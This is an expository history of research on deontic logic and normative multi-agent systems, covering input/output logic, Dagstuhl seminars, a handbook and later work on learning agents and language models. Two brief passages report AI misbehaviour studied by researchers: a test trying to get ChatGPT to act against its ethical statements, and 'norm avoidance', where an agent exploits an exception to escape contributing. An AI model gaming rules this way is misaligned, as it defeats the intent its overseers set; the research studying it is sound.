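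In his talk, "Visualizing Normative Reasoning", van der Torre observed that successful formalisms in artificial intelligence, such as Bayesian networks, come with simple diagrams. Traditional deontic logic also had one, a ranking of situations from better to worse, but the newer logics of norms needed their own. The chapter reconciles the appeal of diagrams with the criticism of UML by recommending that a visual notation have an unambiguous semantics and an accompanying logic.

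The authors usually wrote "deontic logic and normative systems" to show that they meant more than the modal logic of obligation. This broader subject includes constitutive norms, such as "bikes count as vehicles". If vehicles may not enter the park, it follows that bikes may not either. Balke and her co-authors gave a similar example, but suggested that how far a bicycle counts as a vehicle may depend on whether the ban is meant to reduce air pollution or to protect children.

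The broad sense also raises many research problems. One concerns time. A patient may be obliged today to be at the dentist's tomorrow, so a logic has to distinguish when an obligation holds from when the action is due. Another is how to change a body of norms. Carlos Alchourrón and Makinson studied this for legal codes, and their work led to the theory of belief revision, which describes how to adjust a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it.

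The authors doubted that this theory would work for norms without changes, and gave an abstract example that fits a file-sharing community. Everyone must register, and registered members must upload a file. If the community wants to exempt guests from uploading, it can either excuse them from registering or register them and excuse them from uploading. Both solutions rewrite a norm instead of deleting it, and the general principles of belief revision do not determine which is better.

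The chapter also considers what could replace modal logic as the standard for reasoning about norms. It credits input/output logic with progress on permission, contrary-to-duty obligations, priorities and time. This passage contains the phrase "In my order of preference", so one person probably wrote the original text, though nobody has identified the writer. It also praises the logic for supplying proof systems for permission, whereas an earlier passage calls the proof theory of permission "still lacking". The eleven authors evidently did not reconcile all their drafts. They openly acknowledged the larger problem that input/output logic and its rivals ignore interaction between agents, on which social norms depend.

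### A worked example: to help and to tell

The chapter uses Chisholm's story of the man who ought to help his neighbours to compare approaches in words. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, supply the definitions needed to calculate the result in input/output logic. Let h mean that he helps and t that he tells the neighbours he is coming. The symbol ⊤ stands for a condition that is always true. The set of norms G has three members:

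- (⊤, h): he should always help.
- (h, t): if he helps, he should tell.
- (¬h, ¬t): if he does not help, he should not tell.

The fact is ¬h, meaning he does not help. The simplest version of the logic applies the first and third norms and returns h and ¬t. The norm (h, t) does not apply because h is an obligation, not a fact.

Reusable output lets obligations serve as inputs for further norms. Its definition is out₃(G, A) = ⋂{Cn(G(B)) : A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ G(B)}. Here B is any set of statements that contains the facts A, everything that follows logically from its own members, and everything the norms demand in light of them. The output contains only what the norms demand for every such B. In the example, the calculation goes as follows:

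1. The fact ¬h triggers (¬h, ¬t), which gives ¬t.
2. The norm (⊤, h) applies in every situation and gives h.
3. The obligation h returns as an input and triggers (h, t), which gives t.

He should therefore both tell and not tell. The problem already arises as soon as the inputs contain both h and ¬h. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the output contains every statement.

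As in the example of the cottage with the dog, the remedy is to keep only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Any set containing (⊤, h) produces h, which contradicts the fact ¬h, so that norm is removed. The other two remain. Without h as an input, (h, t) does not apply, and the only remaining obligation is ¬t. He should not tell his neighbours that he is coming, which is the answer most people expect.

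Pigozzi and van der Torre also checked that the three norms are coherent before any facts are known and that none of them is redundant. Standard deontic logic has trouble meeting both requirements for this story. But the remedy removes the duty to help from the output exactly when the man violates it. A system that has to punish violations would need to record them separately, perhaps by comparing the facts with the simple output, which still contains h.

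Reuse is controversial when several agents are involved. If John owes Peter $1,000, he should pay, and if he pays, Peter should give him a receipt. Under reusable output, Peter owes John a receipt as soon as the debt exists, even if John never pays. Makinson objected to this, and Pigozzi and van der Torre proposed that agents reuse their own obligations but not those of others.

### Disagreements over method

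In his talk at the seminar, Broersen asked in what sense deontic reasoning is special. He thought researchers should enrich their languages to describe time, action and agents, and then reason about these in the ordinary way. He denied that deontic logic needs to change the rules of inference themselves, as intuitionistic logic does by rejecting certain proofs that classical logic accepts. On his view, Chisholm's story is puzzling only because its four sentences leave out when things happen and who does what.

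The chapter he co-wrote presents both this position and its rival, that deontic conditionals follow their own rules, and concludes that deontic reasoning is special either way. The example of the cottage with the forbidden dog is a good reply to Broersen because it involves no sequence of actions, so adding time to the language does not solve it. Input/output logic is a compromise, since it keeps classical inference but treats norms separately from statements.

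Xavier Parent, another co-author from Luxembourg, raised an objection that affects van der Torre's method more directly. He argued that techniques borrowed from non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel a conclusion, are unsuitable for resolving conflicts between norms because they do not distinguish a violation from an exception. In the worked example, the duty to help disappears whether the man is neglecting his neighbours or has a valid excuse. The chapter leaves open whether these techniques are suitable, and Pigozzi and van der Torre acknowledged the difficulty in 2017.

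The usual programming languages for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions gave little support for deliberating about obligations, sanctions and deadlines. Natasha Alechina wanted to add this support without making the computation infeasible. She argued that this ruled out having agents search for the schedule with the fewest sanctions, because the time required grows exponentially. The same concern applies to constrained input/output logic. A program that tested every subset of 30 norms for consistency with the facts would have to check more than a billion subsets, though a cleverer algorithm might avoid most of them.

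Fernando Schapachnik and Sergio Mera proposed grouping formalisms into families so that researchers could compare both what they can express and how hard they are to compute. This is a challenge for Broersen's programme, since each addition to a language may make reasoning slower. The chapter that Schapachnik and Alechina wrote with six others is less strict than Alechina's talk. Alechina and colleagues noted that some problems that are very hard in the worst case are manageable in practice, and they wanted to know the "practical complexity" of real norms. They advised building usable tools, letting other people apply them to real cases, and revising the theory in light of what was missing.

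Frank Dignum, who co-wrote the first and last chapters, raised a more basic doubt when he told the participants that, after three seminars, it was still unclear why a system with explicit norms should behave better than one without them. He thought that if such systems are more flexible or modular, researchers should be able to explain why, and that people outside the community would need precise answers before they adopted norms.

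## How later seminars and authors used and changed the agenda

The organizers of the fourth Dagstuhl seminar, in March 2015, planned to expand the 2012 roadmap into a handbook, which took more than three years to appear. By then the community was shifting its attention from how to enforce norms to who is responsible when an autonomous system breaks one. Researchers elsewhere also adopted parts of the agenda, but rarely all of it.

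### The plan of 2015

Van der Torre and his three co-organizers chose three themes. They presented social computing and governance as fresh topics, and agreement technologies, which help agents reach agreements with one another, as a more traditional one. According to Schloss Dagstuhl, the chairs told the 40 participants on the first day that the goal was to write a handbook. Mornings began with an invited talk and continued with short presentations. In the afternoons the participants worked in five areas:

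- **Logic and reasoning**, including argumentation, social games and emotions.
- **Modelling**, including law, conflicts between norms and norm dynamics.
- **Engineering**, including agent programming, institutions and data-driven norms.
- **Simulation** of how norms emerge and spread.
- **Applications**, including audit control, cybersecurity and governance.

Each area had smaller groups, and every group presented its findings twice and agreed to write a chapter. The organizers already had a publisher, College Publications, and wanted to send the handbook for publication "in a year's time".

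Several talks continued work on problems from the earlier lists. Viviane Torres da Silva presented a program that detects indirect conflicts between norms. Suppose one norm requires every member of a file-sharing community to keep backups on the server, and another forbids guests to upload. These norms refer to different groups and actions, so they conflict only if guests are members and making a backup is a kind of uploading. The program therefore needs an ontology, a formal description of how such concepts are related.

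In an invited talk on governance, Joris Hulstijn argued that software for following norms works only in the right organizational context. He used cases of failed governance to argue that an organization can build an opposition into its structure, so that people in power have to account for what they do.

### What reached print

In *Handbook of Normative Multiagent Systems* (June 2015), Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues outlined 20 chapters in five parts. They asked authors to start from what people expect of a normative system, not from a favourite formalism. They allowed up to 820 pages for a volume and wanted a paperback at about £20, which students could afford.

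The *Handbook of Normative Multiagent Systems* appeared on 6 August 2018, with 424 pages in four parts. Simulation no longer had its own part, though the book's description mentions it under modelling. For the engineering part, the editors had planned chapters on governance and accountability, data-oriented norms and licences on the web. The description of that part mentions only interaction protocols and the computational organization of normative systems, so one of the new themes of 2015 seems to have received less space than they intended.

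The plan lists Chopra, van der Torre, Verhagen and Villata as editors. A bookseller's record of the published handbook omits Villata, but she was still introducing its forthcoming chapters in April 2018. Eight of the chapters first appeared as articles in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. Pigozzi and van der Torre edited the October 2017 issue, and Villata edited the April 2018 issue.

| Issue | Article | Authors | Subject |
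|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges | Pigozzi, van der Torre | Fifteen open problems |
| 2017 | Detachment in Normative Systems | Parent, van der Torre | Ways of deriving obligations from norms |
| 2017 | Handling Norms by Means of Formal Argumentation | Da Costa Pereira, van der Torre and five others | Conflicts and compliance |
| 2017 | Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions | Lorini | How institutions influence decisions |
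| 2018 | Modeling Norm Specification and Verification | Alechina, Logan, Dastani | Checking the effects of norms |
| 2018 | Modeling Norm Dynamics | Frantz, Pigozzi | The life cycle of norms |
| 2018 | Modeling Organizations and Institutions | Fornara, Balke-Visser | Order among autonomous agents |
| 2018 | Modeling Norms Embedded in Society | Christiaanse | Ethics and design |

Van der Torre co-wrote three of the eight, all in logic. The article on fifteen challenges draws heavily on the seminars. In a footnote, Pigozzi and van der Torre trace eleven of its fifteen problem sections to a technical report from Dagstuhl. They define a normative multi-agent system in almost the same words as the 2005 definition, rather than those of the 2007 one.

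Their list describes problems for logicians, such as moral luck, procrastination and the merging of normative systems, whereas the ten challenges of 2008 described tools for programmers. Both lists include intermediate concepts and conflicts between norms. Conviviality and legal responsibility were headings in 2008 but are not in the new list.

Frank Dignum asked in 2012 why a system with explicit norms should behave better than one without them. Alechina, Logan and Dastani (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave designers a way to investigate this for a particular system. The designer describes the system as a set of states with possible transitions between them, and specifies a property it should have but lacks, such as every file in a file-sharing community always being available. The designer then adds the norms and their enforcement, and a program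 called a model checker determines whether the property now holds.

With this approach, more expressive norms make the computation harder. The approach also answers only half of Dignum's question. These authors define enforcement to include regimentation, which makes violations impossible, so a successful check shows that the rules help, but not that agents should be able to break them.

### Responsibility in 2018

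The organizers of the fifth seminar, in April 2018, wrote that earlier meetings had concentrated on enforcement and that theirs would deal only with responsibility. They chose this topic because a system that lets agents violate norms and then punishes them has to establish which agents, or groups of agents, are accountable (Dastani, Dix and colleagues, 2018, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems (Dagstuhl Seminar 18171)*).

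Delegation between programs was one of the most intensely discussed problems at the seminar. If a member's program asks another program to upload a file and the second program fails to do so, the file-sharing server can register the missing upload without identifying who should be penalized. The subject was less new than the announcement suggested, since legal responsibility had been the tenth challenge in 2008 and Hulstijn had spoken about accountability in 2015.

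Almost every one of the 33 participants, van der Torre among them, gave a short "teaser talk" on the first day. Four working groups then formed, according to Schloss Dagstuhl:

- **Responsibility.** The largest group tried to formalize the concept, found that its members started from very different assumptions, and split up to study selected examples. It produced a working paper.
- **New logics.** This group looked for logics that could represent norms together with responsibility.
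- **Ethics and values.** Its members treated values as an additional layer, which can settle how acceptable it is to violate a given norm. They drafted a paper on the values of water.
- **Machine learning.** This group wanted to build norms and responsibility into learning procedures, which are usually opaque. It considered preparing the training data and adding symbolic reasoning to the learned system.

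The early definitions do not cover the learning group's problem. In 2005, Boella and his colleagues required explicit norms but did not explain how a rule in a file should influence behaviour that a program has learned from examples.

### The guidelines applied to Dutch law

In 2020, Van Doesburg and van Engers used the ten guidelines to assess their own method, Calculemus-FLINT. Calculemus is a five-step procedure in which users state a legal question, collect the relevant sources, write down their interpretation, apply it, and compare their answer with other people's. Users write the interpretation in FLINT, a language that describes an act by its actor, action, object and recipient, the condition that makes it valid, and the facts or duties it creates or ends. The researchers had used the method to derive the tasks of the Dutch immigration service from the Aliens Act, and to compare how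 Britain and the Netherlands exclude people from refugee protection.

They judged that the method did well on the definition of norms, the possibility of violation and changes to the rules. Norms and their sources carry timestamps, so a user can find out which rules applied on a given day. The method did worse on the guidelines about games and coordination, because it could not yet represent how agents choose goals, plan how to reach them or evaluate their success.

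Van Doesburg and van Engers also changed the definition of a normative multi-agent system so that every agent has its own normative system, made up of its own interpretations of the sources. Agents can therefore disagree about what a rule means, as well as disobey or change it. This suits public administration, where a citizen and an official may read the same statute differently.

Their treatment of Chisholm's story is less convincing. They replace "Jones ought to help" with a statement such as "helping is a valid act in this situation", which can be true or false. Jones can then compare the results of his options. But whether helping is better than staying at home then depends on goals, which their method lacked.

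They proposed a new list of ten guidelines. An author should:

1. define norms and the language for representing them;
2. describe how to interpret the sources of norms;
3. introduce a language for actions that change the state of the system;
4. describe how to resolve disputes;
5. describe how agents select goals;
6. describe how agents plan a path to a goal;
7. describe how agents carry out physical actions;
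8. describe how to evaluate those actions;
9. describe how to change the sources of norms;
10. compare the approach with others.

The list makes it easier to compare systems component by component, but it omits some of the old warnings. Authors no longer have to explain why norms are soft constraints or relate their norms to legal, social or moral literature.

### Explanation and learning in 2023

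In April 2023, van der Torre co-organized a separate seminar, "Normative Reasoning for AI". Eight of its 33 participants had attended the 2018 meeting. The programme gave more room to law and philosophy. It had four main topics: what AI ethics can learn from the field of AI and law, deontic explanations, logics for norms with exceptions, and the step from theory to tools.

In their talk, Hulstijn and van der Torre analysed a deontic explanation as an answer, relative to a normative system, to a why-question such as "Why must I wear a face mask?" In the file-sharing community, a member might ask why she must upload a file today. The reason is that she downloaded one yesterday and the community requires an upload for every download. Without this rule, her download would not be a reason to upload.

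The two speakers compared answering a question with resolving a moral dilemma and with choosing an action. In all three cases, logicians can divide the possible situations into groups that do not overlap. The question "Did she upload?" separates the situations in which she did from those in which she did not, and an answer selects one group. A choice between uploading and refusing divides the possible futures similarly. The speakers still had to find expressions in a formal language for constructing or reframing a question, so the talk offered a framework for explanations but not yet a program that gives them.

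Xavier Parent presented a more direct route to such a program. He, Agata Ciabattoni and Nicola Olivetti had developed a proof system for a logic of conditional obligation that can search backwards from a conclusion. The proof of "I should do X" then serves as the explanation. But members of the public may find a proof hard to read, and a working group on explanation listed translation into ordinary language as a separate task.

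Van der Torre also joined a group that tried to model how reasons combine. For each person and issue, its model identifies the relevant features, marks each as counting for or against the action, and derives whether the action is obligatory, forbidden or indifferent. The group acknowledged that the model handled only choices between two options. The model also omitted considerations that affect the force of reasons but are not reasons themselves.

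Christoph Benzmüller addressed the step to tools by describing LogiKEy, a framework he had developed with Parent and van der Torre. It translates different logics of norms into one more general logic, so that existing software can search for proofs and counterexamples. This helps with a problem from 2012, when researchers had many formalisms and few ways to compare them. One objection is that no algorithm can settle every question in the general logic, but Benzmüller thought recent improvements in speed had weakened it.

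Another group, which did not include van der Torre, discussed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In one approach, a logical reasoner supplies the learner with the actions that comply with the norms. This can be slow and handles sensor data and chance poorly. The other approach rewards compliance and penalizes violations. It handles sensor data and chance better, but its results are opaque, and it is unclear how to extend it to complex bodies of norms. The participants agreed to combine the two approaches and expected connecting reasoning and learning to be the hardest part.

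According to Schloss Dagstuhl, another group described a trap for companies whose machines violate norms. When a machine violates a norm, the company adds a constraint that makes this violation impossible. The constrained machine then violates some other norm, and the company adds another constraint. The group thought the resulting behaviour was neither desirable nor predictable. This criticism of actual products repeated the 2008 objection to hard-wired norms.

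In April 2023, Jan Broersen, a co-author of van der Torre's chapter in the 2013 book, spoke about the language models of the time, such as ChatGPT. He was willing to credit them with a weak form of ethical knowledge because they can answer ethical questions. But he argued that they cannot base their own behaviour on this knowledge, and that the methods then in use to restrain them did little to close the gap between knowledge and behaviour. Broersen had tried to get ChatGPT to act against its own ethical statements. Such a test can reveal a gap in one system but cannot establish that every language model must have one.

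### Learning agents and language models in 2026

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which van der Torre supervised in Luxembourg, takes up the combination of reasoning and learning. It builds on Jiminy, the component for ethical advice that van der Torre helped develop. In the new architecture, advisers for the different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the system converts the outcome into a signal that the agent learns from. Alcaraz tested the design on a simulated autonomous taxi.

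He regarded compliance as an obligation, not a negotiable preference, so he did not want the agent to weigh violations against success at its task. The agent can still break a norm, as the 2005 definition requires, but its training prioritizes compliance.

The thesis, which lists the 2013 book among its references, also separates exceptions from violations. Parent had complained in 2012 that some methods for resolving conflicts confuse the two. In Alcaraz's definitions, an exception defeats a norm, so an agent that uses the exception commits no violation. This makes possible what he calls norm avoidance. For example, if the file-sharing community exempts guests from uploading, a program could register as a guest before each download and avoid contributing files without breaking any rule.

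Alcaraz argued that the community cannot rely only on writing better rules, because designers have often overlooked flaws in computer systems. He proposed methods to discourage avoidance during training. He also developed an algorithm that learns the exceptions to a norm from data about behaviour. The algorithm requires the norm itself in advance, so it solves only part of the problem of recognizing norms, the first of the ten challenges.

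Language models offer another approach to that problem. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) cite the 2006 journal article by Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, and object that programmers using symbolic methods have to encode each norm by hand. They gave five models 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about everyday norms, such as queuing and not littering, and asked eight questions about each. The models had to identify the norm and determine whether somebody had followed or broken it, or been praised or punished.

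The models answered 95% of the questions correctly for text and 84% for images. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% for text and 92.5% for images. The hardest stories involved metanorms, under which a bystander also punishes people who fail to punish a violator. Median accuracy on these was 75%, compared with about 96% on ordinary violations.

Six of the eight questions had yes-or-no answers, and "no" was correct in 25 of the 36 cases for each norm, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 69% on those questions. The five models are also from an older generation. Most importantly, the experiment tested whether models understand norms in stories about other people, not whether they follow norms themselves, which was Broersen's concern.

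Recent authors disagree about what the early agenda proposed. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a paper on how language models judge obligations, cites the same 2006 article but presents normative multi-agent systems as an alternative to symbolic deontic logic. Chowdhury and colleagues cite the article for the symbolic tradition they want to replace. Their reading is closer to the original programme, which recommended deontic logic.

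Chowdhury and colleagues left permissions and institutional rules for future work. Their questions cover recognizing norms and detecting violations, which are both part of the 2007 definition. The researchers do not ask who may change a norm, which was a condition of the 2005 definition.
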